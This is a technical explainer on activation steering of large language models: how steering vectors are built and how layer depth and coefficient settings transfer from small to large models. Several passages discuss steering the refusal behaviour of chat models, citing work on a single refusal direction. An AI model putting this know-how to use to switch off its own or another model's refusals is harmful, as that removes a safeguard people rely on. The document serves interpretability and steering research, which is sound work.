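# Choosing steering layers and coefficients for larger language models

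## What must be chosen to steer a model, and what changes when the model is larger?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and computes the next word from them. To steer it, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations at one point inside the model. Such vectors can make a chat model more accepting of correction or less likely to invent facts. For each vector, the engineer must choose two settings, the layer at which to add it and the coefficient by which to multiply it first. Researchers have tuned most published settings on models of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone steering a model ten times that size has to decide how far to rely on those settings.

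### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a starting vector (its embedding), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added once, in the middle of the stack, can still affect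 the output.

Most models today are "pre-norm": they normalize the input of each sublayer. Following the equations of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a layer that receives the residual stream h computes

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Norm is usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The sublayer's input therefore depends on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length. The stream itself is not normalized, and its length tends to grow as layers add to it. The original transformer normalized after each addition. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-norm became the standard because the older arrangement made training unstable. Some newer models also normalize each sublayer's output, and *Stability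 of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) cites evidence that this keeps magnitudes more regular.

The effect of an added steering vector therefore depends on its length relative to h. A vector at right angles to h turns the direction of the stream by about 6 degrees if it is a tenth as long as h, and by about 27 degrees if it is half as long. Adding the same vector to a stream ten times longer barely changes the next sublayer's input.

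### Building a vector and adding it

The steering formula is

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the coefficient. A negative α pushes the other way.

The vector v is usually a difference of means, the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. The best-known version, contrastive activation addition, comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which later papers often cite under the name Rimsky. The paper studies seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2.

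They started from questions with two possible answers, A and B, and wrote each question out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer at the position of that letter, and subtracted the second recording from the first. Averaging the differences over all N questions gives the vector:

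v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The number of prompt pairs (N) ranged from 290 to 1,000, depending on the behaviour. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single letter, so most of what the activations encode about the question cancels out when they are subtracted. The procedure takes under five minutes on one GPU. The researchers rescaled the vectors to the same length across behaviours, then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt during generation.

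Steering with the vector at layer 13 of the 13B model raised the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (acceptance of correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83 at a coefficient of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. For sycophancy, the probability started at 0.63 and fell slightly in both directions, to 0.60 and 0.56. So even within one model, a layer and coefficient that suit one behaviour may do nothing useful for another.

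### What the layer decides

The vector can influence only the computations that come after the intervention layer. Intervening earlier therefore affects more of the model's processing, but early layers may not yet represent the concept that the vector is meant to shift. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared abruptly at layer 10.

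They then tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, which has 32 layers, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has 40. They also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers. It worked at least as well at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. A poor vector can't explain that drop, since they used the same vector throughout. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information for further processing.

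Measurements on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, fit this account. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a single layer in the second half of the model, the processing of later tokens changed little, although those layers did matter for the current prediction. A vector added late may therefore affect little beyond the choice of the next token. This evidence about steering is indirect, because the researchers removed layers rather than adding vectors, and the main results come from ten maths problems.

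*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that recover from steering partway through an answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering at layer 33 produced clearer cases of recovery than steering at layer 50, perhaps because steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance. The researchers chose layer 33 after seeing this, and they acknowledge that the choice could introduce bias. Still, if the explanation is right, someone who wants the steering to last has a reason not to steer too early.

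### What the coefficient trades

The steering coefficient α must be large enough to change the output visibly but small enough not to ruin the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explained both limits using a simplified model, then checked the predictions on eleven real models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. As α increases, the probability that the output expresses the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text (its cross-entropy) rises roughly with the square of α, so a small coefficient increases the error, but only slightly.

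When αv is much longer than everything else in the stream, the normalized sum points in almost the same direction as v, and the model's output settles into a fixed distribution that no longer depends on the prompt. The useful range lies between the two extremes of α. In practice, the curve is less regular than the S-shape predicted by theory. At some layers and for some concepts, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated.

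Coherence, meaning how fluent and sensible the steered text remains, can collapse with a small increase in the coefficient. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports results for steering an 8B Llama model between two values, self-direction and security. In one direction, coherence fell from 90.3 at a coefficient of 3 to 28.5 at 4 and 11.6 at 5, while the steering effect barely changed between 4 and 5 (from −0.33 to −0.35). In a run towards the opposite value, however, coherence was 91.0 at a coefficient of 4. For the Qwen model in the same experiments, even the lowest coefficient tried was too high in some conditions.

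The largest usable coefficient depends partly on which abilities are tested, because a steered model can write fluently and still lose accuracy on other tasks. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose coefficients for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under a cap on lost accuracy across three benchmarks. With a cap of one percentage point, 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no acceptable coefficient other than zero, compared with only one combination at three points. But the settings that met the three-point cap still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems the cap did not cover, by about 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

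The two settings also interact. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers at a constant coefficient, and they concede that different layers may need different coefficients, which could have skewed their ranking. The alternative is to vary both settings together. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which studied steering prose between calm and storm, scored 28 layers at eight strengths each, for a total of 224 configurations. High strengths at middle layers gave the most control, but coherence fell as strength rose.

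### What a larger model changes

A model's size has several components, including its number of layers and its width, which is the number of entries in the residual-stream vector. The layer counts and widths below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), except the Qwen3 widths, which come from Ormerod's *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026).

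| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 5,120 |

Depth and width don't grow at the same rate as models get larger. From Llama 3 8B to 70B, the number of layers increases two and a half times while the width doubles. Qwen3 4B and 8B both have 36 layers but differ in width, whereas Qwen3 14B has 40 layers and 32B has 64. We therefore can't match layers between models from their parameter counts alone.

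A steering vector with 4,096 entries doesn't fit a residual stream of width 8,192, so the engineer has to build a new one on the large model, which is the easy part. The new vector has its own length and is added to a stream with a different residual norm (the length of the residual-stream vector). *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that this norm grows with model size, while papers conventionally report coefficients in raw units. A coefficient of 2 is therefore a different intervention in a 70B model than in a 7B model.

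Training also changes with model size. Meta lowered the peak learning rate, the largest step size used to adjust the parameters, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama 3 8B to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 70B and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for 405B, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can differ even more. The Qwen Team trained its flagship models in several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely by distillation, that is, on the outputs of larger models.

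Chat training may affect how a model should be steered. Panickssery and colleagues built the same vectors on Llama 2 7B before and after chat training, and the two versions grew less alike towards the later layers, apart from a peak of similarity between layers 7 and 15. Differences between a small and a large model from one family may therefore come from training rather than size.

Recent designs also complicate the choice of layer by mixing layer types. The Qwen3.5 design in *ArchSpace* (2026) repeats three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for ordinary attention that uses less compute, followed by one layer of full attention. The halfway layer is therefore a full-attention layer in a 32-layer stack but a DeltaNet layer in a 28-layer one.

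### Relative depth and relative strength

Two ratios make settings from different models comparable. One is relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 13 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.41, which corresponds to layer 32 or 33 in an 80-layer model. Using layer 13 in the larger model would put the vector at 0.16.

Authors number layers differently. Raj counts from 0 and divides by one less than the number of layers, so layer 13 of a 32-layer model is at 13/31, or 0.42. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* divides by the full number of layers, so layer 33 of 80 is at 41.3%. Counting from 1 and dividing by 32 would make Raj's layer 13 layer 14, at 0.44. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 2 7B with 33 layers rather than 32, as happens when the embedding counts as a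 layer. Some code also adds the vector before the numbered layer, and some adds it after. Mixing conventions can shift the target by two or three layers in an 80-layer model, which matters if only a narrow band of layers works.

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the residual norm at the layer where it enters:

relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose the steering vector v has length 1 and the coefficient α is 5. If the residual stream has length 50, the relative strength is 0.1. If the stream has length 200, the relative strength falls to 0.025, and α must be 20 to bring it back to 0.1. Published definitions of relative strength divide by different norms. Raj uses the mean norm at a layer, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the median norm at a layer, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation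 Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm.

The choice between mean and median norm makes little difference, about 1% at the layers selected in the abstention paper. Norms within a layer also tend to be similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a standard deviation of at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models, after the first three layers, and at most 14.6% across all eight models tested. Those figures cover only the last token of each text, so they don't show that one typical norm fits every position.

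An engineer with a good operating point on a 7B model can therefore copy a setting unchanged, convert it through one of these ratios, or drop it and search again. Searching is safe but takes a lot of compute, because eight strengths at each of 80 layers make 640 configurations, each slower to test than on the small model. The engineer has to choose a treatment for the layer and one for the coefficient, and the two may differ.

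## Does the best layer stay at the same relative depth?

Converting a layer by relative depth assumes that large and small models do roughly the same work at the same fraction of their layers. If the large model used its extra layers for something new, layer 32 of 80 would not necessarily correspond to layer 13 of 32.

### Why equal depths might match

Csordás and colleagues tested the assumption on two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They paired every layer of the small model with every layer of the large one. For each pair they fitted a linear map, f, that predicts the large model's residual stream from the small model's, and scored it by its relative error:

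error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

The comparison needs two models that split text into the same tokens. The models must also have been trained independently, because a model trained on the other's outputs might resemble it for that reason alone.

Prediction errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth in the shallow and deeper models, though some stretches of the stack were easier to predict than others. If the deeper model were doing new computations, they should have been hard to predict from any layer of the shallow one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

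They also found that layers change role near the middle of the stack. In Llama 3.1 70B, they measured the ratio between the length of what each layer adds and the length of the stream it adds to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same point, the layers switched from mostly cancelling what was already in the stream to reinforcing it. They then used the logit lens, which decodes the stream at each layer into a prediction of the next word. From the middle onwards, these predictions moved steadily closer to the model's final one.

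So the second half of the stack mostly refines the prediction for the current token. If that holds at every model size, a vector meant to influence later reasoning has to be added before the midpoint, whether the model has 32 layers or 80. Prompt difficulty may not matter much either, since harder maths problems and questions that needed more reasoning steps did not shift the computation towards later layers.

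This evidence concerns what layers contain and do in ordinary use. A linear map can show that two layers hold similar information, but not that they respond similarly to an added vector. The maps also cover only one pair of models.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, comes closer to a test of steering. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, with a paragraph that begins "Wait" or "But". Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes the model carry on instead, and added it at paragraph breaks after layer 20 of 28. Linear maps like those of Csordás and colleagues then carried the direction into three larger Qwen3 models at the same relative depth, about 0.7:

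| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.72 | 31.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.71 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 0.71 | 35.1% |

The last column gives the reduction in generated tokens on 400 maths questions. (The names of the two largest models give total parameters and then the number active for each token, so 235B-A22B uses 22 billion at a time.) Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone don't explain the reduction.

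The depth of 0.7 therefore remained usable while the number of layers more than tripled. Vitenko took it from earlier work and did not tune it, so the result doesn't show that 0.7 is the best depth in the larger models. Vitenko chose a new strength for each model.

### The best layers found so far

A direct answer requires steering at many layers in models of several sizes. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for refusal in the chat versions of Llama 2, steering at each layer separately. It gives a single figure for all three sizes, about 0.4 of the layer count. The layer numbers in the table below are calculated from that figure. *PERSONA* (2026) steered ten personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B at five different layers.

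*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) covers the widest range of models, thirteen from five families. Arditi et al. chose one layer per model for a refusal vector, based on more than the size of the steering effect.

| Study | Model | Steered for | Layers compared | Best or chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | refusal | all | about 13, 16, 32 | about 0.4 |
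| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | seven behaviours | all 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | seven behaviours | all 40 | usually 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 |
| *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | concepts such as Paris | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of depth | same depth at all five sizes | about 0.8 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3 8B | shorter reasoning | range from 18 to 30 of 36 | 22 to 30, about equal | 0.61–0.83 |
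| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5 7B | personality traits | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 of 28 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | refusal | below 0.8 of depth | 14, 26, 21 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 70B | refusal | below 0.8 of depth | 12, 25 | 0.38, 0.31 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | refusal | below 0.8 of depth | 15, 17, 23, 62 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
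| Arditi and colleagues | Yi 6B, 34B | refusal | below 0.8 of depth | 20, 37 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Gemma 2B, 7B | refusal | below 0.8 of depth | 10, 14 | 0.56, 0.50 |

The best relative depth could stay the same as a model grows but still differ between tasks. An engineer who has a good setting for a task on a small model only needs the best depth to stay the same across model sizes. Someone who takes a depth from a paper on another task is making the much stronger assumption that one depth suits every task.

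### Does the depth hold across sizes?

The strongest evidence that the best layer stays at the same relative depth comes from Ali and colleagues, who tried every layer in models with 32 to 80 layers. That range is wide enough to distinguish relative depth from simpler rules. The best layer in the 32-layer model was layer 13. In the 80-layer 70B model, the best layer would still be 13 if the layer number were fixed, or around 61 if the distance from the output were fixed. The observed peak was near layer 32, which is about the same relative depth as in the smaller model.

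The figure of 0.4 is approximate, though. The best layers for increasing and reducing refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one layer apart in the 13B model, and the same in the 70B model. Ali and colleagues also warn that other topics or ways of prompting could give different results.

Panickssery and colleagues used the same method on two of the same models, but their results fit a constant relative depth less closely. The best layer in the 32-layer model was 13, which corresponds to layer 16 of 40. The 13B model usually peaked at layer 14 or 15, between the same layer number and the same relative depth. A difference of one or two layers is small enough to ignore in a 40-layer model, but a proportional error in an 80-layer model would be two to four layers.

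In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, all five sizes of Qwen3 did best at a relative depth of about 0.8. This result looks more regular than it is because the grid used to choose the setting had only three depths, the deepest being 0.8. However, about 0.8 also did best in a separate sweep of six depths from 0.4 to 0.9, so the result isn't just due to the grid stopping there.

A bigger problem is that these models don't differ much in depth. Those from 1.7B to 14B have between 28 and 40 layers. In the 28-layer model, a relative depth of 0.8 is layer 22, six layers from the top. Six layers from the top of the 40-layer model is layer 34, at 0.85, which is too close to 0.8 for a coarse grid to separate reliably. The two rules give clearly different answers only in deeper models. With 80 layers, a relative depth of 0.8 is layer 64, while six layers from the top is layer 74. The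 study also tested models with 24 billion parameters or more, but it compared only depths of 0.67 and 0.8 when choosing their settings.

The main evidence against a constant relative depth comes from Arditi and colleagues. The table below scales the layer they chose in a small model in proportion to the number of layers in a larger model of the same family, and compares the result with the layer they chose in the larger model.

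| From | To | Layer in small model | Converted layer | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 14 of 32 | 35 of 80 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 12 of 32 | 30 of 80 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | 17 of 32 | 42 or 43 of 80 | 62 |
| Yi 6B | Yi 34B | 20 of 32 | 37 or 38 of 60 | 37 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | 10 of 18 | 15 or 16 of 28 | 14 |

Converting the smaller model's best layer to the same relative depth in the larger model works well for Yi and Gemma, whose larger models are not very deep, and tolerably for Llama 3. It misses by 14 layers for Llama 2 and by about 20 for Qwen, in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both. For Llama 2, using layer 14 in both models would have been more accurate. The Qwen error could be larger than 20 layers, because the larger model's best layer, 62, is just short of the cut-off at 0.8 of depth.

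This is limited evidence, because the selection rule picks a single layer using small validation sets of 32 prompts of each kind. When many layers work about equally well, small differences between prompts can shift the choice by many layers. Vitenko saw such a plateau on Qwen3 8B, where layers 22 to 30 behaved alike and only layer 18 was clearly too weak. In that case, converting by relative depth could miss the nominal best layer by several layers and still steer almost as well.

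But a plateau that wide covers about a fifth of the model's layers, and the layers chosen for Llama 2 range from 0.26 to 0.65 of the model's depth. Ali and colleagues studied the same behaviour in Llama 2 models of the same three sizes and found a steady relative depth of 0.4. So either the method of choosing the layer can shift the result by a quarter of the model's depth, or the peak is less stable than their rounded figure suggests. Either way, relative depth is a reasonable place to start looking within one family and one task if the engineer scores the layers the same way on both models, but it isn't precise enough to replace testing the layers.

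### Why one study finds 0.4 and another 0.8

The relative depths in the table vary widely across tasks and model families. The clearest contrast is between the Llama 2 experiments, at about 0.4, and the Qwen3 concept experiments, at about 0.8.

The way researchers measured success probably explains part of the gap. In the Llama 2 studies, they chose layers by scoring the answer letters, A or B. A refusal vector doesn't in itself favour either letter, so the model needs some layers after the intervention to connect refusal with the text of one option, and then with that option's letter.

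The Qwen3 study instead scored the probability of words that belong to the concept, compared with words for a matched concept. For Paris, it compared words such as "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel" with the words for a concept such as Tokyo. A Paris vector can raise the probability of its words directly, with little further processing, so a late layer may be enough. For a related reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded layers at a relative depth of 0.8 or more. They wanted a more general feature, and vectors from these layers can lie close to the directions that produce particular output words. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* itself suggests evaluating concepts without relying on their names, which would help to show whether the late peak depends on the words scored.

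The studies also set the coefficient differently. Panickssery and colleagues used a constant coefficient and kept the vector's original length at each layer. If that length grows more slowly than the residual stream's, steering is relatively weaker at later layers, which makes them look less effective than they are. The Qwen3 study tried five relative strengths at each depth and picked the best combination, which makes the comparison fairer for late layers. However, *PERSONA* found its best layer at a relative depth of 0.71 with a fixed coefficient of 1, so a fixed coefficient doesn't always favour early layers.

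The grids are at most a partial explanation. The three-point grid was too coarse to distinguish a relative depth of 0.75 from 0.8, but it included 0.4, and none of the five Qwen3 models did best there.

Model family may matter as much as the measurement. Arditi and colleagues applied one task and one selection rule to Qwen and Llama models. The selected layer was above 0.5 relative depth in all four Qwen models and below 0.45 in four of the five Llama models, so a depth found on Llama is a poor guess for Qwen even when the task is the same. The other Qwen results in the table, for concepts, personality and shorter reasoning, are above 0.6. The Llama 2 studies and the Qwen3 concept study differ in model family, behaviour, readout and treatment of strength. They also differ in training, since the Llama 2 models were trained for chat and the Qwen3 models were base models, trained only to predict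 text. We therefore can't tell from these results which of these differences explains the difference in depth.

Different behaviours can have similar best layers when the model and readout are the same. The seven behaviours in the Llama 2 study peaked at similar layers, and in *PERSONA* layer 20 was best for eight of the ten traits. Both studies varied the content of the vector but kept the kind of behaviour, the method of building vectors and the scoring the same. An engineer therefore has better grounds for reusing a layer when moving from sycophancy to corrigibility on the same model than when moving from answer letters to free text.

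Broader comparisons are less encouraging. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on up to 36 models. Both compress a few worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, into one vector. Inserting this vector at a single layer should make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. The function vector is added to the residual stream, while the task vector replaces it.

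Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors at every layer of every model on eleven tasks. The best layer varied widely with both the model and the task, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so choosing the wrong layer could reduce accuracy substantially. Even at the best layer, they reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in only 35% of model-task combinations. The researchers found no clear pattern relating these differences to architecture, including the number of layers and the width.

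These results don't transfer directly to ordinary steering, because these vectors are not differences of means and replacing the residual stream is more drastic than adding to it. The results are still evidence against a universal best depth, since the best layer changed with the task even with the same model and method.

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in three models that produce both text and images. The study used vectors built from one medium to steer the other, and compared their effect with that of vectors built from the medium being steered. Vectors from text worked best on images at middle layers in all three models. Vectors from images worked best on text at early layers in UniAR, but at late layers in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

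### Steering one layer, a band or the whole stack

Many published settings steer a band of neighbouring layers, with a vector for each, rather than a single layer. Converting these settings to another model means choosing the band's width as well as its position. Zeng and colleagues kept the band's share of the depth constant, steering four consecutive layers in models of ordinary depth and eight in Emu3.5, which is twice as deep. They centred the bands at about one quarter, one half and three quarters of the stack, which in the 36-layer UniAR meant layers 7–10, 16–19 and 25–28. They report that bands steer more strongly than single layers.

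Part of that advantage may come from a larger total addition, because vectors added across a band of layers accumulate in the residual stream. The sum of n vectors of equal length is n times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, and √n times as long if they are all at right angles to one another. Vectors for one behaviour are usually closer to the first case within a narrow band, since Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from neighbouring layers are similar and that the similarity decreases as the layers get further apart.

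In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a case where this went badly wrong. They steered Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, to write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. Each steering vector was the average activation on the author's real abstracts minus the average on neutral abstracts the model had written about the same papers. A classifier then attributed each steered abstract to one of 203 authors, and style accuracy is the share attributed to the intended author.

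| Layers steered | Style accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–20 | 36.0% |
| 20–22 | 35.0% |
| all 36 | 2.5% |

All three runs used a coefficient of 1. The two narrow bands are practically tied, because one percentage point is about two of the 203 test abstracts. Steering every layer was much worse than not steering. Unsteered abstracts scored 31.0% on a separate test set, since the classifier also picks up on an author's usual topics.

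The likely explanation, according to Popp and colleagues, is that the additions accumulate. At layers 18, 19 and 20, the vectors had average lengths of 13.4, 13.6 and 15.1, while the residual stream had lengths of 39.9, 46.4 and 49.4. Each addition was about a third as long as the stream it entered. If the three vectors pointed in the same direction, their sum would have a length of 42.1, or 85% of the stream's length at layer 20. If they were at right angles to each other, it would be 24.3, or 49%. Both figures ignore how the intervening layers change the earlier additions. Steering three layers is already a strong intervention at those lengths, and adding a vector at all 36 layers could easily push the stream far outside its range during training.

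However, the experiment didn't test steering all 36 layers with a much smaller coefficient, so accumulation may not explain all of the damage. Some of it could come from particular early or late layers where steering does more harm.

A second method in the same study makes accumulation more plausible. Popp and colleagues trained a small network to predict a vector for each layer from three of an author's abstracts. The network learned both the length and direction of each vector, so it could adjust each layer's addition to the others. Steering all 36 layers with these vectors gave a style accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 34.0% for layers 18–20 alone. Evidently, steering every layer need not reduce accuracy if the vectors are trained to work together.

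Even then, the narrow band produced better writing. A judge model compared each generated abstract with the author's real one, and chose the generated version 97.5% of the time with three steered layers and 89.6% with all 36. The judge tends to favour machine-written text, so only the difference between the two rates is informative. An engineer who wants style without losing quality has little reason to steer every layer.

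Steering a band of layers can become too strong in a deeper model, because the same share of depth covers more layers and their additions accumulate. Suppose a setting steers three of 36 layers, with a relative strength of 0.3 at each. In an 80-layer model, the same share of depth is six or seven layers. If the vectors point the same way, the total addition grows from about 0.9 times the length of the stream to about 2 times. A setting that worked on the small model could then produce broken text on the large one, even with the right depth and a correctly converted coefficient.

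To keep the total about the same, the strength at each layer has to shrink as the number of steered layers grows:

new strength per layer ≈ old strength per layer × (old number of layers / new number of layers)

Here that gives 0.3 × 3/6.7, or about 0.13. If the vectors were at right angles, the factor would be the square root of the ratio, giving 0.2. The formula comes from arithmetic rather than measurements, so its result is a starting value for a test. Zeng and colleagues avoided the issue by searching for the usable range of strengths separately in each model.

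A band with a constant number of layers avoids most of the accumulation problem but covers a smaller fraction of a deeper model. A single layer avoids the problem entirely and leaves only one layer position to convert. *PERSONA* used a single layer for simplicity, arguing that one well-chosen layer captures enough of a trait even though the trait is spread over many. On a first attempt with a large model, failures are easier to diagnose with a single layer because the number of additions can't be the cause.

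### Converting a setting from 32 layers to 80

Suppose an engineer has a vector that works best at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, as in the Llama 2 7B experiments, and wants to steer an 80-layer model from the same family for the same behaviour. With the same numbering convention in both models, the conversion is

13 / 32 × 80 = 32.5

so the search should centre on layer 32 or 33. One layer of the small model corresponds to two and a half layers of the large one. Even if relative depth held perfectly, the small model could only place the best layer somewhere between 31 and 34.

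The small model's sweep also shows how far to search on either side. In Llama 2 7B, activations for refusal separated abruptly at layer 10, and a vector from layer 13 lost much of its effect when added around layer 17. Multiplying these layer numbers by 2.5 for the 80-layer model gives layer 25 and layer 42 or 43. That leaves 18 layers to test, from 25 to 42.

Neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so the engineer can start with every fourth layer from 25 to 41. Testing eight strengths at each of these five layers makes 40 configurations, compared with 640 for the full sweep. If layer 33 does best, a second round can compare layers 31 to 35. The engineer should build a new vector at each layer and compare layers at the same strengths relative to the residual stream's norm, so that a larger norm doesn't make steering at later layers look weak.

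This range would not have covered every earlier result. It contains the peak near layer 32 that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2 70B. Arditi and colleagues chose layer 25 for Llama 3 70B, which is at the edge of the range, and layer 21 for Llama 2 70B, which is outside it. So if the best result comes from layer 25 or 41, the engineer should extend the search in that direction before settling on a layer.

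The range also depends on the task. For a concept vector scored by its own words, a small-model sweep like the Qwen3 one would give a depth of about 0.8, or layer 64 of 80, which a search between layers 25 and 42 would miss. A better search would centre on layer 64 and extend up to layer 74, because the Qwen3 results can't rule out that the best layer stays a fixed distance from the output.

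## How do residual norms grow with depth and width, and what does that do to a coefficient?

Even at the right layer, the residual stream of a larger model may have a larger or smaller norm than that of the small model an engineer tuned on. A coefficient that had a clear effect on the small model may then do almost nothing or ruin the text. To convert it, the engineer needs to know how the residual norm depends on the number of layers before the intervention and on the model's width. Simple arithmetic gives growth rules for both, but measured norms fit the depth rules loosely and the width rule hardly at all.

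### Growth with depth

When a layer adds an update u to the residual stream h, the squared length of the sum is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · u) + ‖u‖²

The middle term is positive if u points partly along the stream and negative if it points partly against it. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, which makes the middle term nearly zero, so the squared lengths simply add. If n layers each add an independent update of length a, and the starting embedding is short, the norm becomes

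‖h_n‖ ≈ a√n

In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) derive this rule to explain why norms grow in ordinary transformers. Under the rule, growth slows with depth. The norm doubles between layers 4 and 16 and doesn't double again until layer 64. If the updates all pointed the same way, their full lengths would add and the norm would grow in proportion to n. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) expect roughly linear growth early in training, when the layers' outputs still point much the same way as the embedding.

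Updates of equal size would barely turn a stream that has grown much longer, though, so the later layers would have little influence. As Franke and colleagues point out, a layer that has to overwrite what is already in the stream must write a vector of about the same length as the stream. Suppose layers keep pace to some degree, so that each update is a constant fraction c of the current norm. Every layer then multiplies the norm by the same factor g, and growth is exponential:

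‖h_n‖ = ‖h_0‖ × gⁿ

If an update's length is c times the stream's, the norm grows by a factor g of 1 + c when the update points along the stream and √(1 + c²) when it is at right angles to it. For the norm to grow 4.5% per layer, updates must be 4.5% as long as the stream if they point along it, or about 30% as long if they are at right angles.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream norm grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, a fivefold increase. The same rate over all 48 layers would give an eightfold increase. Updates orthogonal to the residual stream would have to be longer to produce this growth, so the actual updates must point partly in the stream's direction. At least some of the growth comes from the weights, since from layer 30 to layer 43, later MLPs write longer vectors even when given random inputs of a fixed length.

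The most likely explanation is that layers can't easily erase features from the residual stream. To delete a feature, a layer would have to add its exact opposite at the right length, but the layer's input has been normalized, which removes the information about length. It is much easier for a layer to outweigh old features by adding slightly larger new ones, and if every layer does this, the norm grows exponentially. There are exceptions, as the norm falls over parts of the stack in some models from the research group EleutherAI. Those models may have learned to predict the norm well enough to cancel old features.

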